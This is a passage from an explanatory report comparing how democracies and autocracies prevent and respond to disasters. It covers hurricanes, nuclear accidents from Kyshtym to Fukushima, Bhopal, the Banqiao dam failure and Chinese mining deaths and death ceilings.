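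Cuba, a one-party state, has one of the world's best records of protecting people from hurricanes. In November 2001 the government moved about 700,000 people out of the path of Hurricane Michelle, a powerful storm that killed five Cubans. The charity Oxfam America counted 16 deaths in Cuba from six hurricanes between 1996 and 2002. The island was poor throughout this period, which suggests that income alone does not explain how many people die in disasters.

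The Cuban system relies on organization more than on equipment. The authorities hold a national exercise every year before the hurricane season. Neighborhood committees know which residents are old, ill or unable to walk, and officials arrange transport and places to stay. The state can also compel people to leave. The same committees watch residents for signs of political dissent, so this protection comes with a degree of surveillance that voters in many democracies would reject.

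Keefer and colleagues' findings help explain the difference between the two autocracies. Cuba's Communist Party is organized in every district and expects to remain in power for generations, whereas Myanmar's generals relied mainly on the army. Experience probably mattered as well. Hurricane Flora killed more than a thousand Cubans in 1963, four years after the revolution, and the government developed its civil defense system over the following years.

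This is close to what Jennifer Bussell, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, would predict. She argues that ruling elites prepare for natural hazards when past disasters and a strong opposition make them fear that the next disaster could threaten their rule. How well they prepare then depends on the state's capacity. But fear of unrest alone can lead to very different policies. Cuba's leaders responded to it by saving lives, while Myanmar's leaders separated survivors from one another.

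The same autocracy can respond differently to disasters depending on where they happen. After the 2008 earthquake in Sichuan, an economically powerful province, China's government mounted a relief operation that won praise abroad. Quiroz Flores and Smith call its help after the 2010 earthquake in remote Qinghai half-hearted. That earthquake killed more than 2,600 people in Yushu, a Tibetan area, where Dhungana reports allegations of forced relocation and of corruption in the relief effort.

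Outsiders cannot easily check how such governments perform. After an earthquake in Tibet in January 2025, Chinese media reported 126 deaths. Some Tibetans questioned the figure, but China controls access for independent journalists and observers, and the authorities censored survivors who challenged the official account on social media. Cuban figures also come from the government, but a hurricane that killed hundreds would be hard to hide because so many Cuban families have relatives abroad.

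Autocracies include both Cuba and Myanmar, so their death tolls should vary more than those of democracies. Quiroz Flores and Smith found this pattern. Countries with the largest coalitions had fewer deaths on average, and their death tolls varied much less than those of other countries. However, the comparison does not adjust for income, and the other countries include newer democracies such as Indonesia and the Philippines as well as dictatorships. Some of the wider variation must therefore come from poverty and from the mix of countries in that group.

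### Why voters neglect preparedness

Elections encourage leaders to avoid deaths, but not necessarily to prepare for disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), by Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, compared American presidential election results in each county with government spending on disasters there. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage.

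Disaster relief is easy to see because it comes with news coverage, payments and a visit from the president. When a flood barrier works, daily life continues as usual, and few people thank a politician for it. The drawbacks of preparation, such as higher taxes and limits on where people may build, are immediate.

This is compatible with the finding that elected leaders lose office after deadly disasters. Preparation prevents deaths, but when disasters are rare, one is unlikely to strike during a given leader's term. Suppose a town has a 2 percent chance of a severe flood each year. The chance over a mayor's four-year term is just under 8 percent, so a mayor who ignores the levees will probably leave office before anyone finds out. If voters give no credit for good levees, repairing them protects the mayor only when a flood comes during the term.

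The incentive to prepare is stronger where disasters are frequent. A politician in a place that floods every other year will probably face the consequences personally. This fits Keefer and colleagues' finding that earthquake-prone countries lose fewer people in comparable earthquakes. Voters who remember the last disaster may also be more willing to pay for protection against the next. When a hazard is rarer, an elected government has less experience to learn from and its leaders gain less by preparing.

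Foreign aid can make the neglect worse. In work that Quiroz Flores and Smith cite, Charles Cohen and Eric Werker argue that a government expecting help from abroad may spend too little on prevention, or leave people exposed so that it can attract aid and steal it. This danger is greatest where victims cannot remove their rulers, but an elected government in a poor country also saves money if donors pay for the rescue.

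Some elected governments prepare well. Japan enforces strict earthquake codes, and Indian states such as Odisha have sharply reduced cyclone deaths since the 1990s. In *Institutional Capacity for Natural Disasters*, Bussell identifies economic strength and perceived risk as the clearest predictors of how much countries invest in preparedness, but says they explain little where leaders have no electoral reason to invest or the bureaucracy cannot carry out the work. Elections thus seem to help most when voters already take the danger seriously and officials are competent enough to act on it.

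### When disasters change regimes

Disasters can also affect regimes, which complicates all these comparisons. In November 1970 a cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in East Pakistan, then under military rule from West Pakistan. Anger at the government's feeble response strengthened the movement for autonomy, which won an election the following month, and the region became independent as Bangladesh a year later.

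A regime can also use a disaster to reassert its power. The anthropologist Denboy Kudejira, whose work Dhungana describes, calls this "disaster authoritarianism". His example is Zimbabwe after Cyclone Idai in 2019, when the government restricted independent groups' role in the longer-term recovery. People who depend on a government for food and shelter are also in a weak position to oppose it.

Both effects would distort the statistics. If deadly disasters bring down autocracies, some of the deaths will appear in the records of new democracies, and democracy will look less protective than it is. If disasters help rulers tighten control, some high death tolls will appear in the records of countries that the disasters made autocratic, which will make democracy look too protective. Ferreira and Vesco and colleagues reduce the problem by measuring political conditions in the year before each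 flood. This prevents a flood from changing its own country's score, but it cannot remove the influence of earlier disasters on the country's type of government.

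## Nuclear accidents from 1957 to Fukushima

Unlike earthquakes, nuclear accidents happen in plants that governments build, own or license. Regime type could therefore affect how often they happen, how much harm they do, and whether engineers and regulators learn enough from one accident to prevent another. Serious nuclear accidents are very rare, so the evidence comes from a handful of cases.

### Kyshtym and Windscale

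In autumn 1957, two plants that made plutonium for nuclear weapons had major accidents eleven days apart. The first happened on September 29 at Mayak, a secret Soviet complex near the town of Kyshtym in the southern Urals. Liquid waste there gave off so much heat that its storage tanks needed constant cooling. *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957* (Rabl 2012) describes how one tank's cooling system failed unnoticed. The waste reached 350°C and exploded, bursting the tank's 160-ton concrete cover.

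The explosion released 740 petabecquerels of radioactivity, according to the Norwegian Radiation Protection Authority's *The Kyshtym accident, 29th September 1957* (2007). (A petabecquerel is a million billion radioactive decays per second.) About 90 percent of the material fell within 5 kilometers, and the wind carried the rest along a strip some 300 kilometers long. The authorities took 22 months to move about 10,700 people out of 23 rural communities. Only about 1,100 people left within the first 17 days. Most of the others stayed for at least eight months, and at first they took in radioactivity mainly through bread made from local grain.

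The British accident was a fire in a reactor at Windscale, on the coast of northwest England. Energy built up in the graphite of the reactor's core, and operators had to release it periodically by heating the core. On October 8 they applied a second round of heating too soon and too fast, which an official inquiry under the physicist William Penney considered the main cause of the accident. On October 10 the operators discovered that uranium fuel was burning, and they put the fire out the next day.

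The Soviet and British governments both rushed to make nuclear weapons. Soviet leaders kept demanding more bombs in less time, and Rabl reports that 17,245 Mayak workers received excessive doses of radiation between 1948 and 1958. The British government wanted material for a hydrogen bomb before a test ban could stop it. Managers changed the fuel in ways that made the reactor run hotter, and they dismissed their staff's warnings. Elections did little to restrain the British program because voters knew almost nothing about it.

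The Windscale fire released about 1,800 terabecquerels of iodine-131, according to *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I* (McNally, Wakeford and colleagues, 2024). Iodine-131 collects in the thyroid gland, but its half-life is only eight days, compared with 29 years for strontium-90, the main long-term danger at Kyshtym. British officials could therefore protect people without evacuating anyone, mainly by banning local milk. The ban lasted about six weeks in the worst-affected area, and about three million liters of milk was discarded.

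McNally and colleagues followed people born in Cumbria between 1950 and 1958. Five of the 4,709 born in the more contaminated areas developed thyroid cancer between 1981 and 2020, a lower rate than in the rest of the county. With so few cases, the study cannot rule out an increase of about 50 percent. In 1988 the British government estimated from radiation doses that the accident would eventually cause about 100 cancer deaths. Nobody has a reliable death toll for Kyshtym.

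### Who kept the secrets

The Soviet government did not acknowledge the Kyshtym explosion until 1989. The exiled scientist Zhores Medvedev revealed it in the West in 1976, but Western experts dismissed his account. According to *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019), a blog post, Medvedev was much closer to the truth than those experts were. The American government had also helped to hide the accident. Rabl writes that the CIA had a clear picture of it by 1960 but kept it from the public, partly to protect the new nuclear industry and to avoid questions about safety at Hanford, the American government's plutonium site.

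Windscale, by contrast, was the first atomic accident to make newspaper headlines, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The British government could not easily have kept its milk ban secret, but it did suppress the inquiry's report. Penney's committee interviewed 37 people and finished its work on October 26, according to an introduction to the *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*. On November 8 Prime Minister Harold Macmillan told Parliament he was anxious to provide "the fullest possible information", according to Hansard (1957), the official record of debates. He then published a less technical version of the report. Learning on Screen's *Windscale accident papers released* (1988) summarizes a radio report that Macmillan ordered the rewrite after warnings that the original would damage confidence in the industry. The original became public only in January 1988.

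The government later played down the importance of this secrecy. The energy minister Michael Spicer said in Hansard (1988) that everything in the newly released documents about the fire's causes and effects was already public. Critics had also accused the government of hiding a release of polonium, a highly toxic element. Spicer later replied, also in Hansard (1988), that employees of the Atomic Energy Authority, which ran Windscale, had mentioned the release in two scientific papers in 1958. But few members of the public would have read those papers. In Hansard (1989), a member of the House of Lords said the government had concealed another accident at Windscale earlier in 1957 that contaminated more than 800 dairy farms.

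Britain also lacked independent experts. When an opposition member asked Macmillan for an independent committee to investigate future accidents, Macmillan replied that all the real experts worked for the Authority in one way or another. A free press and an elected parliament are less useful for questioning an organization when everyone who understands its technology works for it.

### An open inquiry at Three Mile Island

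American investigators were much more open after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979, when a reactor lost cooling water through a valve that had stuck open. A light in the control room went off when the valve received the signal to close, and the operators assumed it had closed. They thought the reactor had too much water, so they reduced the emergency supply, and about half the core melted. The reactor's thick containment building kept in most of the radioactive material. People nearby received, on average, less radiation from the accident than they would from a month of natural background exposure.

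The owner of the Three Mile Island plant at first played down the accident, but reporters and state officials questioned its account within hours. President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, which took testimony in public and reported within seven months. It found that a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, and that the operators there had also cut the emergency water. An engineer at the supplier of both reactors had urged the company to warn its customers, but no warning reached Three Mile Island.

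Kemeny's commission criticized the operators, their training, the control room and the federal regulator. The regulator tightened its rules on training and emergency planning. Power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and circulates reports of near misses so that a warning like the one from Davis-Besse reaches every plant. The companies had a strong financial reason to cooperate, because a second accident could have closed all their plants.

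### Chernobyl

The reactors at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, were a type called the RBMK. In most Western reactors, the cooling water also slows neutrons down, which keeps the chain reaction going, so the reaction weakens if the water boils away. In an RBMK, graphite slowed the neutrons and the water mainly absorbed them. When the water turned to steam, the reaction could speed up and boil still more water. The control rods, which operators insert to stop the reaction, were also flawed. Their graphite sections pushed water out of the bottom of the core as the rods entered, so an emergency shutdown could increase the power for the first few seconds.

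Soviet specialists had known about these dangers for years. A reactor of the same type near Leningrad became unstable and damaged its fuel in 1975, and tests at a plant in Lithuania revealed the problem with the rods in 1983. Safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency reported in 1992 that the designers had promised after the 1983 tests to modify other plants but had not done so. The operating instructions also did not explain the danger.

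On the night of April 25–26, 1986, operators at Chernobyl's fourth reactor were testing whether a turbine slowing down after a power cut could run the cooling pumps until diesel generators took over. A request for electricity from Kyiv had delayed the test by about ten hours, leaving it to a less prepared night shift. When the reactor's power fell almost to zero, the operators withdrew most of the control rods to raise it and went ahead at a much lower power than planned. At 1:23 a.m. they pressed the emergency shutdown button. The power surged, and explosions destroyed the reactor.

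Pripyat, where nearly 50,000 people lived, was about 3 kilometers from the Chernobyl plant. The authorities did not tell its residents about the accident or begin evacuating them for about 36 hours. On April 28, monitors in Sweden detected the fallout, and that evening Soviet television broadcast a brief announcement. Three days later, the May Day parade in Kyiv went ahead as usual.

The delay did lasting harm to children in the countryside, who went on drinking contaminated milk. By 2005 doctors had diagnosed more than 6,000 thyroid cancers, about 15 of them fatal, among people exposed as children or teenagers. Many of these cancers came from the milk. Britain had banned milk within days in 1957, when scientists knew much less about the danger. But communist Poland, with almost no information from Moscow, began giving children protective iodine on April 29 and reached about ten million of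 them. Poland's quick response suggests that Moscow's secrecy did more harm than one-party rule as such.

Two workers died on the night of the Chernobyl accident and 28 more died of radiation sickness within months. Estimates of later deaths depend on what scientists assume about the effects of small doses of radiation. By a common rule of thumb, a dose of 10 millisieverts, equal to a few years of natural background radiation, raises a person's risk of fatal cancer by 0.05 percentage points. If a million people each receive that dose, the predicted toll is 500 deaths. Nobody could detect those deaths among the roughly 200,000 cancer deaths expected in that group anyway.

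In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and governments, estimated that the accident would eventually kill up to 4,000 of about 600,000 of the most exposed people. Researchers at the International Agency for Research on Cancer estimated about 16,000 deaths across Europe by 2065, and Greenpeace suggested 93,000. Much of the difference comes from how many lightly exposed people each estimate includes.

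*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) puts the cost of the emergency response and later decontamination at about $68 billion. According to GZERO Media (2026), the concealment shattered the public's faith in glasnost, the Soviet leadership's new policy of openness.

### Fukushima

Japan was a wealthy democracy with a free press when a magnitude 9 earthquake struck off its northeast coast on March 11, 2011. The reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant shut down as intended, but a tsunami about 14 meters high flooded the backup generators that powered their cooling systems. Three reactors melted down over the following days.

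The Tokyo Electric Power Company had designed the Fukushima Daiichi plant to withstand a tsunami of 5.7 meters. In 2008 its engineers calculated, based on a government assessment of earthquake risk, that a wave could reach 15.7 meters. Managers asked for more study instead of building defenses, and told the regulator about the figure only four days before the disaster. The Onagawa plant, which belonged to another company, was closer to the earthquake but shut down safely. Its builders had put it almost 15 meters above the sea because one engineer insisted on preparing for a very large tsunami. Both plants operated under the same government and regulator, so regime type cannot explain the difference.

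Japan's parliament set up an independent commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa. After interviewing more than 1,100 people, the commission in 2012 called the Fukushima accident "profoundly manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The main regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and officials moved from the ministry into jobs at power companies. When regulators considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of electricity, they asked the companies for reasons why this was unnecessary.

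Japanese officials also withheld information during the crisis. A government computer system predicted where the radioactive plume would drift, but officials did not publish the forecasts in time, and some families fled into the plume's path. TEPCO avoided the word "meltdown" for two months, and in 2016 it admitted that its president had told staff not to use it.

Fear and disruption killed far more people than radiation did. The government has attributed one death to radiation, that of a plant worker who developed lung cancer. About 50 hospital patients and nursing-home residents died during or soon after hurried evacuations. Fukushima Prefecture has certified more than 2,300 deaths as related to the disaster, mostly among elderly people whose health declined after they left home. That total includes some people displaced by the earthquake or tsunami.

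Officials had good reason to evacuate people while they did not know how large the release would become. But they could have moved frail patients more carefully, or sheltered some in place. The land clean-up may also have gone too far. *Scientific justifications for the political decision-making on environmental remediation* points out that nobody decontaminated land in Cumbria after Windscale or Chernobyl, whose fallout also reached the county, and argues that Japan could have learned from that experience.

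### Too few accidents to compare

By the end of 2024, the world's power reactors had operated for a total of 20,163 reactor-years, according to The Primer Desk, which credits the IAEA. (A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year.) In that time, reactor cores melted in three major accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one accident per 6,700 reactor-years, but with only three events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in about 2,300 to one in about 33,000.

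Two of the three accidents happened in democracies, but so did most of the world's nuclear power generation. Makarin and colleagues count 363 reactors in 1985, of which 294, or 81 percent, were in democracies. If every reactor had been equally likely to have an accident, the chance that at least one of the three would happen outside a democracy would have been

1 − 0.81³ ≈ 0.47.

One accident in an autocracy is therefore about what one would expect if regime type made no difference, but it would also be compatible with reactors in autocracies being several times more dangerous. A different list of accidents leads to the same uncertainty. *Airborne Radioiodine*, a scientific review, lists the three meltdowns and Windscale as the only reactor accidents that released enough radioactive iodine to matter for public health, and three of those four happened in democracies.

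Smaller accidents are more common, but records of them are less complete in some countries than in others. Makarin and colleagues used a database of nuclear incidents from 1950 to 2014 that its compilers consider comprehensive for democracies but incomplete for other countries. The Soviet Union, for example, concealed a partial meltdown at Chernobyl's first reactor in 1982. Simply comparing recorded incidents would therefore make autocracies look safer than they were.

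The case histories show more about the causes of accidents. At Davis-Besse, in Lithuania and at TEPCO, somebody had identified the danger years before the disaster, but the warning either did not reach the operators or did not lead to action. This happened under both regime types. American engineers were freer than Soviet ones to publish what they knew, but a company that feared expensive repairs could still ignore them.

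### Severity and learning

Chernobyl did by far the most damage. It released about 1.76 million terabecquerels of iodine-131, nearly 1,000 times as much as Windscale and roughly ten times as much as Fukushima. One reason is that RBMK reactors had no full containment building like the one at Three Mile Island. Soviet designers did not have to defend that choice before independent regulators or hostile experts in public hearings, as American companies did. But Windscale had no containment either, and it had filters on its chimneys only because the physicist John Cockcroft insisted on them. His colleagues called them "Cockcroft's Folly", but they trapped most of the radioactive dust during the fire. Secrecy about weapons work and the lower standards of the time may explain weak safeguards just as well as autocracy does.

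The evidence is better that openness reduced harm after a release. British families learned within days not to drink the milk, while Soviet families did not, and villagers near Kyshtym had to leave their homes without explanation. The division between democracies and autocracies is not clean, because Japan failed to publish its forecasts. Still, Japanese citizens could measure radiation themselves and publish the results, which quickly exposed gaps in the official information.

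Openness also helps people learn from accidents, which has given democracies an advantage, though not a consistent one. The Kemeny commission on Three Mile Island published its criticisms within months, while Britain withheld Penney's full report on the Windscale fire for three decades. Japan replaced its discredited regulator with a more independent one in 2012, but only after the Fukushima disaster. The Soviet Union initially blamed the Chernobyl operators and sent several plant officials to labor camps. It nevertheless modified its remaining RBMK reactors and joined an international agreement to report accidents that might affect other countries. An autocracy can therefore correct a dangerous design once the world knows about it, but the Soviet Union had kept secret the earlier accidents that could have prompted the same changes.

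Democracies can also undo what they learned. In *When Power Becomes a Liability*, Lovering describes how President Donald Trump fired a commissioner of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission without giving a cause, and warns that such interference could turn the public against nuclear energy. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observes that Chernobyl and Fukushima led the public to associate nuclear accidents with corruption, secrecy and leaving decisions about risk to too few people.

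### The price of retreat

Countries can also overreact to an accident. Makarin and colleagues studied 34 countries that had built nuclear plants. After accounting for income, they found that annual growth in the number of operating reactors fell after Chernobyl by about 1.2 reactors in each democracy and 0.3 in each of the other countries. Democracies had been building faster before the accident, so they had more room to slow down.

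Nuclear power's competitors also added to the opposition, taking advantage of public fear through the same institutions that let citizens demand safety. Makarin and colleagues estimate that American fossil fuel companies increased their campaign donations by about 40 percent relative to other firms in the 1986 election cycle. Members of Congress who received more of this money became more likely to vote against nuclear power. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions began giving more speeches against it, but did not talk more about health or clean air in general.

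This probably had two harmful effects. Because democracies built few new reactors, they kept old ones running, and the average age of their reactors rose by nearly four years relative to those in other countries. Newer designs are safer, and the researchers estimate that this aging raised the risk of a lesser accident at a typical reactor in a democracy. With less nuclear power, countries also burned more coal, oil and gas, which polluted the air.

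To estimate the effect on health, Makarin and colleagues used satellite data from 2001 to 2020 to measure how pollution changed in nearby cities when a nuclear plant opened. From this they calculated that each additional plant would save about 816,000 years of life. They also estimated that Chernobyl had reduced growth by 0.301 reactors per country per year, which over 34 countries and 38 years comes to

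0.301 × 34 × 38 ≈ 389 reactors.

Multiplying the two gives their total of about 318 million years of life lost.

They warn readers not to take this number literally, with good reason. The calculation multiplies a count of reactors by the benefit of a whole plant, although many plants have two or more reactors. It also attributes the entire slowdown to Chernobyl. American utilities had stopped ordering new reactors by the end of the 1970s, and oil prices collapsed in early 1986, which made nuclear power less attractive just before the accident. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* calls the accident only one of several factors.

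Even if the true figure were only 1 percent of Makarin and colleagues' estimate, it would still be about 3.2 million years of life, which is large compared with the direct harm from Chernobyl. If Chernobyl caused 16,000 cancer deaths and each took 30 years of life, the total would be 480,000 years. This comparison leaves out the meltdowns that a larger nuclear industry might have had, which Makarin and colleagues could not estimate because there have been so few. Losses from nuclear accidents are heavy-tailed, so a single severe accident near a large city could change this comparison considerably.

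## Bhopal, the Banqiao dam and deaths at work

The deadliest chemical accident on record happened in December 1984, when gas from a pesticide factory killed thousands of people in Bhopal, the capital of the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh. Dams that collapsed in the Chinese province of Henan in 1975 probably killed even more, though few people abroad learned of it for twenty years. India had elections and a free press and China had neither, but officials in both countries had ignored warnings.

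### The gas leak at Bhopal

The American company Union Carbide owned just over half of the Indian firm that ran the Bhopal factory. The factory made an insecticide from methyl isocyanate, a liquid that boils at 39°C and gives off a vapor that burns the eyes and lungs. The liquid also reacts violently with water, so operators have to keep it cool and dry.

On the night of December 2, a large amount of water got into a tank holding about 40 tons of the liquid. The two reacted and gave off heat, which sped up the reaction. The liquid boiled, the pressure rose, and around midnight a safety valve opened to keep the tank from bursting. Most of the contents escaped as gas over the next two hours or so.

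The factory had several defenses against such a leak, and all of them failed. Managers had shut down the refrigeration unit months earlier. A scrubber meant to neutralize the gas was on standby and was too small for a release this large. A tower for burning off gas was out of service because workers had removed a section of pipe for repair. Water jets could not reach the top of the stack where the gas came out. The gas was heavier than air and drifted through crowded settlements where people were asleep.

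Investigators still disagree about how the water got in. Factory workers said it leaked through faulty valves while they were flushing nearby pipes. Union Carbide said a disgruntled employee had deliberately attached a hose to the tank. But sabotage would not explain why so many safety systems were out of use at once.

The state government confirmed 3,787 deaths at Bhopal. Amnesty International estimated in 2004 that more than 7,000 people had died within days and another 15,000 over the following two decades. Beck (2016), in *The Risk Implications of Globalisation*, cites a World Health Organization figure of 2,500 but enters 20,000 in his own database. Many victims were poor migrants who were not on any register, and families buried or cremated bodies before anyone had counted them. Doctors could not easily tell which later deaths from lung disease the gas had caused.

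### Why the warnings failed

The journalist Rajkumar Keswani began looking into the factory after a gas leak killed a worker there in December 1981. He published several warnings in his small Hindi weekly in 1982, one of which compared Bhopal to a city on the edge of a volcano. In June 1984 he repeated them in a larger newspaper. Union Carbide's American engineers inspected the factory in May 1982 and listed dozens of hazards, including a possible toxic release. In September 1984 another company team warned that a runaway reaction could occur in the methyl isocyanate tanks at a sister plant in West Virginia. As with the Davis-Besse warning before Three Mile Island, nobody passed this warning on to the people who needed it.

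When state legislators asked about the factory in December 1982, the labor minister told them that it posed no danger to Bhopal and was too large an investment to move. His department had little ability to judge the danger, because it had about 15 inspectors for more than 8,000 factories, and those in Bhopal had little training in chemistry.

Voters put little pressure on the government because few of them knew what the tanks contained. The danger was also harder to see than hunger, since a storage tank looks the same whether or not its refrigeration is on. People living beside the factory wanted secure homes, and in 1984, an election year, the state government gave many of them legal title to the land they had settled on. This popular measure helped to keep people in the path of the gas.

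Punishment afterwards was weak. The Congress party, which governed both the state and the country, won a large majority in the state election of March 1985, helped by sympathy after the assassination of Prime Minister Indira Gandhi. Union Carbide paid $470 million in a 1989 settlement, less than $1,000 for each of the half a million people injured. An Indian court convicted seven former managers in 2010 and sentenced them to two years in prison, but Union Carbide's American chairman never stood trial.

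Publicity did lead to reforms. India passed a new environmental protection law in 1986. The same year, the United States Congress required companies to tell the public which hazardous chemicals they stored, information that people in Bhopal had lacked.

### The collapse of the Banqiao dam

The Chinese government built the Banqiao dam in the early 1950s to control floods on the Ru River, and later strengthened it with Soviet advice. The dam was made mainly of earth, which washes away quickly when water flows over the top, so its safety depended on releasing water fast enough through its gates and spillways. Engineers designed it for a flood expected once in 1,000 years, and estimated the size of that flood from a short rainfall record.

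During the Great Leap Forward, officials in the surrounding region built more than 100 other dams and tried to store as much water as they could. Chen Xing, a hydrologist, objected that this neglected flood control and would waterlog farmland. According to many accounts, he recommended twelve sluice gates for Banqiao and officials cut the number to five, though others say this happened at a nearby reservoir. His superiors called his designs too conservative, labelled him a "right-wing opportunist" and removed him from his post. Critics of grain procurement had suffered similar treatment in the purge of 1957.

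In August 1975 the remains of Typhoon Nina stalled over Henan. More than 1,000 millimeters of rain fell in three days at the worst-hit places, about twice what the Banqiao dam's designers had allowed for. Officials at first refused to let the dam's operators release more water, because areas downstream were already flooded. Communication lines then failed. Early on August 8 the water washed away the Banqiao dam and the Shimantan dam on a neighboring river. In all, 62 dams failed. Floodwater destroyed most of them, and the military bombed some to divert the flow.

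A wave several meters high and about 10 kilometers wide swept across the plain. In Shahedian, just below Banqiao, officials had evacuated people, and 827 of about 6,000 died. The evacuation order did not reach neighboring Wencheng, where about half of the 36,000 residents died. An effective warning system could therefore have saved many thousands of lives despite the mistakes in the dam's design.

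The official count was about 26,000 deaths. Other Chinese figures range from about 86,000 to 230,000, and the higher ones include people who died of hunger and disease while surrounded by floodwater. Beck uses a total of 171,000, made up of 26,000 immediate deaths and 145,000 later ones. He lists them all under Shimantan, although other accounts attribute this toll to the whole group of dams.

China's newspapers did not report the scale of the Banqiao disaster. Human Rights Watch brought it to wide attention abroad in 1995, and the government did not stop treating death tolls from natural disasters as state secrets until 2005. Chinese engineers still knew what had happened and adopted stricter flood standards. Secrecy mainly prevented the public from asking which other dams had too few gates.

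India had a similar failure four years later. In August 1979 the Machchhu II dam in Gujarat, also made largely of earth, collapsed in a flood far larger than its spillway could handle. Estimates of the death toll range from 1,800 to 25,000. News of the collapse spread at once, but the state government shut down the judicial inquiry before it could report. Indian engineers had underestimated the largest possible flood, as Chinese engineers had, although no purge had silenced them. Politics contributed more clearly to the number of dams in Henan and the decades of concealment than to the underestimate of the flood.

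### The fall in Chinese mining deaths

Most workplace deaths happen in accidents that get little public attention. *Workplace accidents and deaths decline in 2025* (Jiang, 2026) reports more than 18,000 workplace deaths in China that year. The nine accidents that officials classed as major killed 129 people, or 0.7 percent of the total. Making routine work safer could therefore save far more lives in an ordinary year than preventing every major accident.

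Coal mining used to be among the most dangerous work in China. Eco-Business' *China cites rise in coal deaths despite drive to cut output* reports an average of 7,619 deaths a year from 1996 to 2000. At that rate, coal mines killed as many people in three and a half years as the Henan dam failures did by the official count. Deaths then fell 95 percent, from 6,995 in 2002 to 333 in 2018, according to Hellenic Shipping News' *China’s coal mines report steady safety improvement*. The government set up a separate mine inspection system in 1999 and closed thousands of small, dangerous mines while total output grew.

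American mines remained much safer. The federal mine-safety agency's *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025* lists 12 deaths in 2018. Chinese mines produced about five times as much coal that year but had nearly 28 times as many deaths, so their death rate per ton was roughly five times as high. But the United States was already a democracy in 1957, when 478 of its 254,725 coal miners died, a rate of 1.9 per thousand and about 15 times the rate in 2025. Elections alone did not make American mines safe, and China achieved a similar improvement without them.

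These Chinese figures may not be fully reliable. Green, in *China claims coal mine deaths down to record low*, mentions persistent doubts about death counts and cover-ups. China Daily's *41 sentenced over fatal mine accidents* (2026) describes a court case, which ended in October 2026, over iron mines in Shanxi province where 54 people died in 48 accidents between 2006 and 2022. Contractors failed to report some of the accidents, which delayed rescues, and the two owners paid officials more than 11 million yuan in bribes. Almost all of the accidents killed only one person, which made them easier to conceal than an explosion that kills dozens.

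Even so, concealment is unlikely to explain the whole decline. If officials had counted every coal death in 2002 but only one in five in 2018, the true toll in 2018 would have been 1,665, still 76 percent lower than in 2002. Major coal-mine accidents, which are harder to hide, also fell from 76 in 1999 to two in 2018.

Despite the improvement, a gas explosion in May 2026 at the Liushenyu coal mine in Shanxi killed 82 people and left two missing. It was the worst mining accident in China for more than a decade. The national regulator had listed the mine as disaster-prone in 2024 (ABC News, *China investigates mine-safety official for corruption after deadly gas explosion*, 2026). The county's Communist Party chief had inspected it a few months before the explosion (Zhang, *In China's coal country, party chief called to account*, 2026). He and the head of the province's mine-safety bureau came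 under investigation afterwards. Chinese officials can thus lose their careers over deadly accidents even though they do not face voters, but their superiors decide which failures to punish.

### Political connections and death ceilings

Chinese companies can also use their influence to keep safety inspectors away. In *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, Fisman and Wang (2015) studied 276 publicly traded companies in mining, chemicals, metals, construction and similar industries from 2008 to 2013. They counted a company as politically connected if one of its top executives had been a vice mayor or an official of equal or higher rank.

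Connected companies had 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 employees, compared with 0.024 at the others. After adjusting for other differences between companies, Fisman and Wang found a death rate two to three times as high at connected companies. The same pattern appeared when a company gained or lost a connected executive, so permanent differences between companies cannot explain it.

Their evidence suggests that connections work mainly by preventing inspections. In years without a fatal accident, they found no public report of a major safety violation at any connected company, while just under 5 percent of comparable unconnected companies had one. This protection seems to end once workers die. Connected companies' share prices fell by up to 9 percent relative to other companies' in the 30 trading days after a fatal accident, and their well-connected executives tended to leave within a year.

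The study covered only Chinese companies, so it cannot show whether such protection is more common in autocracies. In Japan, a democracy, regulators were close to the power companies before Fukushima. But an opposition party or a newspaper in a democracy can gain by exposing a dangerous company and the officials who protect it, whereas a Chinese reporter who investigates a former mayor takes a considerable risk.

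The central government tried to change officials' incentives. In 2004 it began giving each province a "death ceiling", a maximum number of accidental deaths for the year, which the province divided among its cities. Provinces then began adopting "no safety, no promotion" rules, which blocked the promotion of officials whose areas missed their targets. By mid-2014, 20 of 31 provinces had done so. Fisman and Wang compared companies before and after these rules were adopted and found that death rates fell, mostly at connected companies. One would expect this if officials had been ignoring safety problems at those companies and now had a reason to stop.

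The ceilings also gave officials a reason to lie. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017), a later study by the same two economists, found that far fewer provinces reported death tolls just above their ceiling than just below it. If a province's ceiling is 500, honest counting should produce 501 deaths about as often as 499. A cluster just below the limit suggests that officials leave out the last few deaths or report them the next year.

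The targets could easily have both saved lives and led officials to hide deaths. An official with 560 deaths and a ceiling of 500 might prevent 40 by closing dangerous mines and hide the other 20. Statistics would then show 60 lives saved instead of 40. Fisman and Wang checked for underreporting in their study of politically connected companies. For accidents with three or more deaths, government and company figures mostly agreed, and the newspapers they searched never reported an accident that official sources had left out. But those newspapers also worked under censorship, and the check is much less informative about accidents that killed only one person.

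Elections and promotion targets therefore have different weaknesses. Voters may not notice a danger until it kills many people. Promotion targets can make officials care about thousands of separate deaths that would never decide an election, but the central government depends on those same officials to count the deaths.

### Corruption, wealth and accidents across countries

Cross-country studies of industrial accidents contain surprisingly little about democracy. *Public sector corruption and the probability of technological disasters* (Yamamura, 2011) uses EM-DAT's records of industrial, transport and other man-made disasters. Its main results cover 86 countries from 1984 to 2008 with one measure of corruption, and 92 countries from 1996 to 2008 with another.

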